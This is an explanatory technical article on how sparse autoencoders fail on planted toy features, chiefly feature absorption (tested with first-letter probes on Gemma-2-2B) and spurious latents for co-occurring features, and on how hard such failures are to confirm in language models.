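# Sparse autoencoder failures shown with planted features but not confirmed in language models

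## What a sparse autoencoder should recover, and why language models offer no ground truth

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can interpret one at a time. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal workings. Researchers scaled the method up quickly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a one-layer language model. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4.

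Sparse autoencoders fail in several specific, repeatable ways on artificial data, where the experimenter knows which features they should recover. It is much harder to establish whether they fail in the same ways on a language model, because nobody knows which features they should recover there.

### Features, directions and superposition

A language model reads text in short pieces, or tokens. For each token, each layer of the model produces a vector of numbers, the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model that much of this research uses, the vector has 2,304 entries. A feature is a property that the model represents in such a vector, for example that the text is in Arabic script. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the model represents several features at once by adding their directions together:

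$$x = b + \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant offset, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ (a vector of length 1), and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. For any given input, $a_j$ is zero for nearly all features. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

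If all feature directions had to be at right angles, a layer of Gemma-2-2B could hold at most 2,304 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can exceed that limit by training a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored additional features at angles other than 90 degrees. Storing more features than dimensions in overlapping directions is called superposition. The overlap causes interference. If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature active at strength 1 registers at 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A threshold can filter out these weak readings as long as few features are active together, and in a space of thousands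 of dimensions the overlap between any two directions can be far smaller. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

Superposition makes it hard to recover features from their sum. For example, if a plane contains two features, $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0, 1)$, and $g$ is the unit vector halfway between them, then the activation $(1, 1)$ equals both $f_1 + f_2$ and about $1.41g$. The activation alone doesn't determine which description is right. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that few features are active on each input, which favors $g$ because it uses one direction instead of two. This answer is correct if the model has a separate feature along $g$. If the model has only $f_1$ and $f_2$, the result is a spurious latent for their combination, which is one of the failures covered in later sections.

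### How the autoencoder works

The autoencoder first maps the activation to a longer vector $z$, which is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the function $\sigma$ decide when a latent fires. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_j$ that latent $j$ writes into the reconstruction. The set of all these directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

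$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises vectors $z$ that are not sparse, and the third, which some versions omit, keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. Researchers hope that the $d_j$ end up equal to the $f_j$, but no term in the loss directly rewards this.

Most of the variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. The earliest uses ReLU for $\sigma$, which sets negative numbers to zero, and penalises the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activations. This penalty shrinks even the latents that should be active. For example, if a single latent should output 2 and the loss is its squared error plus its activation, the loss is lowest when it outputs 1.5. The TopK autoencoder of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations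 on each input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across $n$ inputs. Some inputs then use a single latent and others more than 80. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets everything below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents. Researchers call the average of that number L0.

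Two further designs appear in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a large test bed of artificial data. A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents by adding up the losses of nested sub-dictionaries (the first few latents, then a larger set that includes them, and so on). The earliest latents must therefore reconstruct the input by themselves, so they tend to represent common, general concepts. A Matching Pursuit autoencoder has no separate encoder. It picks the decoder direction with the largest projection on the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder $k$ times.

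### Planted features and the scores they allow

A toy experiment starts with known features and uses the sum above to compute activations. In the generator that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe, the experimenter draws a random direction for each feature and sets the probability $p_i$ with which it fires. To make features occur together, the generator draws one Gaussian random number per feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers. Feature $i$ fires when its number exceeds the threshold $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a firing probability of 10% has a threshold of 1.28. Two such features with positively correlated numbers fire together more often than they would by chance, while each still fires on 10% of inputs. An optional rule stops a "child" feature, such as golden retriever, from firing unless its "parent", dog, is active.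 The generator then gives each firing feature a random strength and adds the weighted directions to produce one artificial activation.

The autoencoder trains on these sums alone and never receives the planted directions. Afterwards the experimenter, who has kept them, can score the result. The simplest score is the cosine recovery that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use. For each planted feature it takes the most similar decoder direction:

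$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is stricter. It pairs latents with features one to one, in whatever way makes the total similarity highest, and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |\cos(f_i, d_j)|$$

for $L$ latents and $N$ features. Both scores look only at the decoder. Latent F1 examines the firing: it treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present) in their harmonic mean.

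Suppose an experimenter plants two features at right angles, each present on 10 of 100 inputs and never together. The trained autoencoder has two latents. One points halfway between the features and fires for both, while the other never fires and is at right angles to both. Cosine recovery is 0.71 for each feature, which looks respectable. MCC matches each latent to only one feature, so one feature is paired with the dead latent at a cosine of 0, and the average is 0.35. For each feature, the blended latent fires on every occurrence, but half of its firings are for the other feature, so its F1 is 0.67. The dead latent's F1 is 0, which makes the mean 0.33.

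A latent can also match a feature's direction without firing every time the feature occurs. If it points exactly along the feature but fires on only half of the feature's occurrences, and nowhere else, it has a cosine of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Feature absorption, where a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs because a more specific latent already represents the general feature there, produces this kind of gap between cosine and F1.

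### What is missing in a language model

All of these formulas require the planted directions or a record of when each feature fired, and a language model comes with neither. Training adjusts billions of weights to predict the next token, but nobody specifies which features the weights should encode or how many. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models consist of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

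Human labels are not a full substitute for ground truth, because they may not match the model's features. A researcher can label every token that is the letter L, but the model may have one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). A latent that fires only on the capital would then look defective when compared with the label, even though it correctly matches one of the model's features.

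Reconstruction error can be measured without ground truth but can't replace it, because wrong dictionaries can also reconstruct well, as the direction $g$ did above. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by devoting a latent to every possible activation, and would reveal no structure. Finite dictionaries can have a milder version of this problem. In one of the planted data sets of Korznikov and colleagues, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of 3,200 planted features had a decoder direction with a cosine above 0.8. That is still a fairly loose reconstruction (their autoencoders on language models reached 85%), and a TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all the planted features on the same data. The failure was therefore avoidable, but a researcher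 without the planted features would have had little reason to suspect it.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, such as whether another language model can describe what a latent responds to, or whether a few latents are enough to classify texts by topic. Chanin audited six such measures and found two that, at some settings, fell as the autoencoder trained. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions whose directions or firing patterns they had tied to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge. In one constrained version, the decoder directions were not fully random, since they could turn up to 37 degrees from their starting points, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that began at right angles. Even so, a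 high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

### An early attempt to do without ground truth

In a 2022 interim report, a small team trained an ordinary L1 autoencoder on toy data with 512 planted features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. It recovered the features almost completely across a roughly tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries from one to eight times the true size. The team found those ranges by comparing the decoder with the planted directions. A language model has no known directions to compare against, so they would have to choose the penalty and dictionary size without that check.

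They proposed three approaches. The first was to widen the dictionary until some latents permanently stopped activating, on the theory that latents are left over only once every feature has its own. The second was to raise the sparsity penalty and look for a plateau where the loss barely changed, which coincided with good recovery on toy data. The third was to train dictionaries of different sizes and compare them, reasoning that there are many wrong dictionaries and only one right one, so agreement should indicate success.

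On a six-layer model with 31 million parameters, the three approaches gave no clear answer. No dead latents appeared in the layer the team examined most closely, even in the largest dictionaries. The loss showed no distinct peak, and dictionaries of different sizes agreed poorly. The team could not tell whether this was because the model differed from the toy data or because the autoencoders were flawed. A brief follow-up on a much smaller model produced plots closer to the toy ones, and the earlier mismatch was attributed to undertrained autoencoders.

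Comparing dictionaries also has a weakness in principle, because it relies on errors being random. Most of the failures in the following sections are not random. The loss favours them, so two autoencoders can make the same mistake and produce matching dictionaries.

### What it takes to confirm a toy failure

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that artificial data provide a lower bound: if an autoencoder fails when features are linear directions, the case it was designed for, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a language model. This is a good argument that something will go wrong, but it doesn't establish which failure will occur or how often. That depends on how many features there are, how strongly they correlate and how they nest, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set these quantities to match a real model. Showing that a particular failure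 in toy data also occurs in a language model requires three things, and evidence that supplies only some of them is indirect.

For a toy result to apply to a language model, the conditions that produce the failure must hold there too. If a toy autoencoder mixes two features because they are correlated and the dictionary is too narrow to represent both, someone has to show that the language model has two such features, that they are correlated, and that the dictionary trained on it is also too narrow. The last condition is usually assumed, because nobody knows how many features the model has.

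Confirming the failure in a language model requires finding its specific signature, an effect that the toy model predicts and other defects would not produce. For example, a latent might fail to fire on exactly those inputs where a certain other latent fires, or a decoder direction might shift towards a particular correlated feature as the dictionary shrinks. Poor classification by latents is not enough, because almost any defect would cause it.

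Finally, confirming a failure in a language model requires ruling out other explanations. A combination that looks spurious may be a real feature of the model. The concept may not correspond to a single direction, the labels may be wrong, or, as in 2022, the autoencoder may not have trained for long enough. The pattern may not even depend on what the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that common quality measures are broadly similar for trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, and transformers with random weights.

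## Feature absorption: a toy-model failure confirmed with first-letter probes

In feature absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one. This can happen when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a latent for "short" may fire in place of the general "starts with S" latent. The specific latent's decoder direction includes some of the general feature's direction, so the reconstruction stays accurate. To a researcher who looks only at inputs where the general latent fires, it will look like a clean detector for words starting with S, and the researcher won't notice the S words on which it fails to fire.

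Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the failure in *A is for Absorption* and measured it in language models before they had a toy model of it. The first version of the paper described the gaps in dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B and called them a likely consequence of the sparsity penalty. Toy experiments followed in a blog post, *toy models of feature absorption in saes*, and the later version of the paper includes them too. The toy model therefore explains something they had already seen, which is weaker support than a successful prediction, but it did suggest remedies that researchers could try on a language model.

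### Four planted features

Chanin and colleagues planted four features at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 fired with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05, all at strength 1. The autoencoder had an L1 penalty and four latents, one for each feature. When the features fired independently, it recovered all four perfectly.

The experimenters then changed one condition so that feature 1 could fire only when feature 0 did. This made feature 0 a parent and feature 1 its child, and absorption appeared. When both features were present, the child's latent fired but the parent's did not.

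Of the scores from the previous section, absorption lowers F1 for the parent's latent and cosine similarity for the child's. Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. The parent's latent still has a cosine of 1 with the parent, but it fires on only 20% of inputs, so its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. The child's latent has an F1 of 1, but its decoder points halfway between the two features, with a cosine of 0.71 to each.

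### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Call the parent's direction $f_0$ and the child's $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of autoencoders that differ in one number, $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$ of the two latents are:

$$e_0 = f_0 - \delta f_1, \quad e_1 = f_1, \qquad d_0 = f_0, \quad d_1 = f_1 + \delta f_0$$

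If only the parent is present, the activation is $f_0$. The parent's latent outputs 1, the child's outputs 0, and the reconstruction is exact. If both are present, the activation is $f_0 + f_1$. The parent's latent now outputs $1 - \delta$ and the child's outputs 1, which gives

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta) f_0 + (f_1 + \delta f_0) = f_0 + f_1$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so the reconstruction error does nothing to discourage absorption. The L1 penalty does depend on $\delta$. Its average over inputs is

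$$p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{parent only}}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption for the probabilities above. The derivation lets $d_1$ grow longer than 1, which could itself lower the penalty, but the conclusion also holds if every decoder direction must have length 1. The child's latent then has to output $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ when both features are present, and the sum of the two latents' outputs still falls from 2 without absorption to about 1.41 with full absorption.

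The proof compares only autoencoders within this family and doesn't rule out a lower-loss solution outside it. The evidence that training produces absorption comes from the toy experiments.

Absorption leaves an asymmetry between encoder and decoder. The parent latent's encoder direction has a negative component along the child feature, which turns the latent off when the child feature is present, while its decoder direction contains only the parent feature. The child latent's encoder responds only to the child feature, but its decoder direction contains both features. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might be used to detect absorption, but note that it could have other causes.

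Exact co-occurrence and constant strengths are unrealistic, so further runs relaxed both assumptions. With a variance of 0.1 in the parent's strength, absorption became partial. When both features fired at strength 1, the parent's latent output 0.22, against 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. At a parent strength of 0.90 it output 0.12, and at 0.75 it output 0. These numbers fit an account in which the child's latent always adds about 0.78 of the parent feature to the reconstruction and the parent's latent supplies any remainder. In another run, 5% of the child's firings came without the parent, and the parent's latent still weakened to 0.67 when both were present.

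Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. It appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents per input, trained on a toy model with 12 features. Representing parent and child with one latent frees an active latent for another feature, which improves the reconstruction.

### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of a word, because it is a general concept with many specific cases. The prompt gives a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") and then an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Gemma-2-2B performs this task well for both short and long tokens. The researchers examined the activation at the token "dog", which should already contain information about the spelling.

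For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads a concept from activations, on 80% of the tokens and kept the other 20% for testing. They then searched for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out, but none of the dictionaries matched the probes' F1. In the sparsest dictionaries, the first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall. Absorption is one of many defects that would produce low recall.

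In one layer-3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on "snake", "soggy" and "steam" but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead, as it does for "SHORT" and other variants of the word. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, against 0.52 for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction (5 × 0.12 = 0.60, against 0.52).

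Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses that component. They removed one latent at a time and measured the change in the model's raw score for the letter S minus its average score for the other 25 letters. They kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the calculation so that inserting the autoencoder did not itself alter the model's output. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they subtracted the S direction from latent 1085 and removed only what was left, there was no significant effect. The latent's effect on the model's answer therefore came from its small S component.

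### Counting absorbed cases

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues used a four-step procedure:

1. Find every latent that detects the letter, adding latents to a small classifier one at a time for as long as each raises its F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps harmless splits out of the count. One dictionary, for example, has separate latents for words starting with "l" and with "L".
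2. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would change the model's answer, using a gradient-based approximation to save time.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

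The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. The mean rates for Gemma are plotted on a scale from 0 to 35%. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates. The rates showed no clear pattern across layers and varied widely between letters. Absorption also occurred in dictionaries that the team trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK autoencoders on Llama. In all, *A is for Absorption* presents evidence from hundreds of dictionaries.

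The causal check restricts the method to layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it gives its answer. In later layers, removing a latent at the word's position has little effect, whether or not absorption has occurred.

### What made the test possible

Spelling has properties useful for testing absorption that few other concepts share. Researchers can label every token in the vocabulary by its first letter without judgement calls. They also know the hierarchy in advance, because "short" always starts with S and so do many other words. The co-occurrence that causes absorption in the toy model therefore holds by definition, at least for the labels. Absorption shows up as a latent failing to fire on a word that starts with its letter, and researchers can count these failures without knowing the exact direction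 of the true feature. The model can also name the letter when prompted, so they can check whether removing a latent changes the answer. This check is needed because a probe alone could pick up information that the model never uses.

Together, these findings provide much of the evidence needed for confirmation. The condition for absorption is present, and the signature is specific because a particular latent must fire in place of the missing one and carry the missing direction. Insufficient training is a poor explanation for such an orderly substitution, but one other explanation is harder to rule out.

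### Is the probe's direction a separate feature?

In the toy model, the experimenter knows that parent and child are separate features, but in Gemma this is an assumption. Gemma might represent "short" with a single word feature rather than a word feature plus an S feature. The direction of that single feature would have a small S component, because the first letter is one of the things the model stores about the word. Latent 1085 would then match a real feature, and latent 6510 would be correctly inactive. The probe would still detect S in the activation, and removing the S component would still change the model's answer.

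Some of the results favor absorption. The letters with the most gaps differ considerably between dictionaries trained on the same Gemma activations, which suggests that the autoencoder causes many of the gaps. This evidence isn't decisive, because a wider dictionary also has more room for latents that correctly represent individual words. Under either explanation, someone using latent 6510 to detect words starting with S would miss "short".

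The thresholds cast less doubt on whether absorption exists than on its measured rate. Chanin and colleagues chose them by inspecting the data, but argue that any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0, and give similarly wide ranges for the other two thresholds. The effect of latent 1085 is far above any of these. The measured rate is probably too low, because the procedure ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction.

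Later work often uses a different version of the metric. Karvonen and colleagues built one into SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, it replaces the removal of latents with a direct measure of how much each one contributes to the probe's direction. For a latent with activation $z_j$ and a probe direction $p$, the share is

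$$\frac{z_j\,(d_j \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

This is faster and works at every layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the component. The cut-offs also changed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) follows the benchmark and allows up to three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 to the probe. Most of the absorbing latents in the original study had cosines between about 0.05 and 0.15, so this minimum would exclude some of them. Rates from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench left out the absorption metric because he considered it a diagnostic for one specific failure, not a measure of general quality.

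### Remedies and replications

If the toy model describes the right mechanism, a change that prevents absorption in toy data should also reduce it in a language model. Researchers have tested this with two designs and got different results.

The first remedy forces each latent's encoder and decoder to share one direction, which rules out the asymmetry that absorption needs. This seemed to solve the problem in toy data, but *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the toy-model post, reports that autoencoders of this kind trained on Gemma-2-2B still appeared to show absorption "or something similar". *Broken Latents* also found that the remedy fails in toy data when there are fewer latents than features. The original toy model had four of each, but a real dictionary may well have fewer latents than features. Some of what looks like absorption in Gemma could therefore be feature hedging, a separate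 failure caused by having too few latents.

The second is the Matryoshka design, which encourages its earliest latents to keep firing for general features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested it on a toy tree of features adapted from Chanin and colleagues. A standard autoencoder absorbed the parent features, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true features. The design also lowered measured absorption in Gemma-2-2B. This is good evidence that the toy mechanism contributes to the gaps in language models, although the measurement again relied on first letters.

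Much of the later work has kept to the first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), for instance, reuses it with its own rule that a latent represents a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the metric to families of concepts in GPT-2 as well as to letters.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied word meanings in Pythia-160m, another small model, using families such as fruit with its members apple, banana and pear. They use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a single latent for the parent replaces separate latents for its children. Their theory adds up the cost of each option when $k$ children are active at once. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ in sparsity and reconstruct the input exactly. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, where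 $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each child from the parent. The parent latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The result doesn't cover "short" because a token is only one word, so $k = 1$ and the single parent latent can never have a lower sparsity penalty.

Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test of this theory, predicting a correlation of −0.6 or lower between each family's threshold and how often its members shared the same most active latent. They found +0.41 and traced most of it to differences in family size. They then developed a new measure based on how closely decoder directions match the parent and child directions. On held-out families, it gave correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 in two layers. But the measure doesn't record whether a latent fires, and Zhang and colleagues state that their theory doesn't predict the skipped cases that Chanin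 and colleagues counted. Their findings therefore neither replicate nor refute the first-letter result.

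## Latents that fire for combinations of co-occurring features

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, as "short" implies S. When features often occur together without one implying the other, the sparsity penalty can still favour a single latent for the combination. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six features. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square using one latent for blue and one for square. A dictionary with nine latents can give every pairing its own latent and describe the blue square with one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this example to explain why a wider dictionary can be further from the model's features than a narrow one. The larger dictionary has no latent for blue, so a researcher looking for blue would have to know which three latents to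 combine.

A conjunction latent fires only when two or more features occur together. It is spurious if the model has no separate feature for the combination. The hardest part of identifying a spurious conjunction latent in a language model is finding out whether such a feature exists.

### Why one latent can be cheaper than two

Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024) describes a model with three features and an autoencoder with three latents. Features A and B are common and often occur together, while C is rare. Ideally, each feature would get its own latent. Till argued that the autoencoder may instead learn one latent for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together, leaving none for C. A researcher would then find a latent that looks interpretable but matches no single feature of the model, and would have no sign that C exists.

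Till gives no figures, so this example adds some to his argument. Suppose the three features are orthogonal and always fire at strength 1. When A and B occur together, two separate latents each output 1, so the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. A combined latent that points halfway between the two features, like the direction $g$ earlier, needs to output only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are exact, but the combined latent lowers the penalty by $0.586\lambda$.

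This saving disappears if the latents for A and B also fire, so the encoder has to switch them off when both features are present. A ReLU encoder can do this with negative weights. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the strengths of the two features in the activation, the three latents can be

$$z_A = \text{ReLU}(x_A - x_B), \quad z_B = \text{ReLU}(x_B - x_A), \quad z_{AB} = \sqrt{2}\,\text{ReLU}(x_A + x_B - 1)$$

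The outputs are $(1, 0, 0)$ for A alone, $(0, 1, 0)$ for B alone, and $(0, 0, \sqrt{2})$ for both together. A commenter on Till's post sketched an encoder of the same form.

The construction is exact only because the strengths are fixed. When strengths vary, the combined latent causes reconstruction errors that the simple argument leaves out. If A and B both fire at 0.8, the combined latent outputs $0.6\sqrt{2}$, and the reconstruction contains each feature at strength 0.6. If both fire at 0.5, all three latents output 0, and the reconstruction contains neither feature. A smaller bias would reduce these errors, but the combined latent would then also fire on A alone.

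Losing C has a price too. Without a latent for C, every occurrence of C adds an error of 1. With one, it adds a penalty of $\lambda$. Giving up the latent therefore costs $1 - \lambda$ for each occurrence of C, and the combined latent saves $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda$ each time A and B occur together. The loss favours the combination when

$$0.586\,\lambda\, p(AB) > (1 - \lambda)\, p(C)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and C occurs on 1% of inputs, so the right-hand side is 0.008. If A and B occur together on 10% of inputs, the left-hand side is 0.0117 and C loses its latent. If they occur together on 5%, the left-hand side is 0.0059 and C keeps its latent. The two sides are equal when A and B occur together 6.8 times as often as C. The inequality ignores shrinkage from the L1 penalty, which raises this threshold to about 7.6 when included.

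The penalty strongly affects how common the combination must be. Ignoring shrinkage again, it must be 1.7 times as common as C at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 32 times as common at $\lambda = 0.05$. A weak penalty therefore protects rare features, but it also reduces the pressure to describe each input with few latents. Till doubted that any setting would avoid both problems.

The inequality compares only two dictionaries, and training might produce neither. Still, it agrees with the control run in the absorption experiments, where four features fired independently and the autoencoder recovered all of them. The most frequent pair in that run occurred on 1.25% of inputs, a quarter as often as the rarest single feature. That is far too rare for a latent for the pair to displace a latent for a single feature.

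With a fourth latent, the autoencoder can represent C as well as the combination of A and B. The combined latent then lowers the penalty without worsening reconstruction. By this calculation, spare latents should go to combinations even if A and B are independent and coincide only by chance. Many combinations are possible, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs. Till added that when the proportions of A and B vary, further latents may go to different mixtures of the two before a rare feature gets its own.

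### Another explanation for feature splitting

Till used the argument to reinterpret feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent from a narrow dictionary. In a dictionary with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues had found one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. With 16,384 latents, they found one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model's own features might be finer still, and that the latents in the narrow dictionary might summarize them.

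In Till's account, the model might have just a few separate features, for "the", mathematics and topology. The wider dictionary has room for rarer combinations, so its latents are more specific, and those that share "the" as a component also point in similar directions. A dictionary with enough of these combinations would not need a latent for "the" by itself. Both accounts predict the clusters of similar latents that Bricken and colleagues saw, so observing feature splitting isn't enough to distinguish them.

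Till proposes adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which would discourage the combined direction because it has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its parts. One commenter tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same sparsity, but this doesn't establish that the resulting latents match the model's features any better. Another commenter found that latents in a GPT-2 dictionary are much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions are. Latents for combined features would produce that pattern, but so would a model that stores related features in related directions.

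### Two pairs of planted features

Three weeks after Till's post, a small team tested the argument on four planted features, which can be pictured as two colours (blue and red) and two shapes (square and circle). Every input contained one colour and one shape, with all four pairings equally likely and feature strengths between 0 and 1. The team trained a small network to pass the four features through two dimensions, then trained L1 autoencoders on the two-dimensional activations. The network placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other, so the activation for a blue square pointed diagonally between the blue and square directions.

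In the first data set, the colour and the shape on each input had the same strength. Five autoencoders trained at one setting mostly learned the diagonals, and only one of them found any of the planted features. Other learning rates and penalties did not solve the problem. In the second data set, the two strengths were independent, and to the team's surprise the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found the planted directions, but other runs at the same settings learned diagonal directions and reached a lower loss.

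The team also tried two versions of the cosine penalty. Neither helped, because a penalty on cosine similarity is the same for the four diagonals as for the four planted directions. In both sets, the directions are at right angles or opposite to one another.

Commenters objected that the planted features were not necessarily the right answer, since the autoencoder receives only the activations and no information about which axes the experimenter intended. In the first data set, every activation lies on one of the diagonals, so a latent for each diagonal describes every input with a single number. One commenter considered this a success. The team had already conceded in the post that the pairings might be the more natural description of these data. Replying to the comments, they agreed that the true features of the first data set were not the ones they had intended. They still saw a problem,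 because researchers use autoencoders to find the features that are actually present. They also doubted that two sets with exactly one active feature each were a good model of language.

The objection is weaker for the second data set, whose activations fill a square evenly. The square's edges run parallel to the planted axes, so the data do contain information about them. The variance is the same in every direction, although one commenter argued that it is again greatest along the diagonals, and the team accepted this. The L1 penalty favours the diagonals. If the colour has strength $a$ and the shape has strength $b$, the penalty for latents along the planted directions is $a + b$, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals also reconstruct every input exactly, but their penalty is $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$, which averages 0.94, so the loss is slightly lower for the wrong axes.

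Even so, these latents differ somewhat from the ones Till described. In that exact solution, the latent along the blue-square diagonal also fires for a blue circle whenever blue is the stronger of the two features. Each input usually activates two latents, as many as with the planted directions. The autoencoder has rotated its axes rather than learned a detector for the combination.

In a third version, three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature. With four latents, the planted directions now had a lower average penalty than the diagonals (0.63 against 0.77). More of the autoencoders found the planted features, but many still failed, and no setting of the learning rate or penalty worked reliably. Because the planted features have the lower loss at that dictionary size, these failures must come from the training process. Till had noticed a similar problem in the first data set,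 where most autoencoders did not reach the diagonal solution even though it had a lower loss. He suspected that training gets stuck easily in so few dimensions. The team's preliminary runs with more features and larger dictionaries got stuck less often.

The experiment also did not test half of Till's argument, that combinations can displace rare features. All four features were equally common, so none was rare enough to be displaced.

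### Features that coincide only by chance

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) is a more recent toy study that is relevant to what happens to spare latents, although it was designed for a different question. The researchers planted between 10 and 100 features in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature fired independently on 20% of inputs, always at strength 1. They trained L1 autoencoders with 8 to 100 latents on the activations, then presented features one at a time and in pairs.

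If features combine cleanly, the latents that fire for a pair should be all the latents that fire for either feature alone. Recall is the share of these expected latents that fire for the pair, and precision is the share of the firing latents that were expected. With Till's encoder, both would be 0 for the pair A and B, because only a new latent for the combination fires. If that latent fired alongside the two expected ones, recall would be 1 and precision 0.67.

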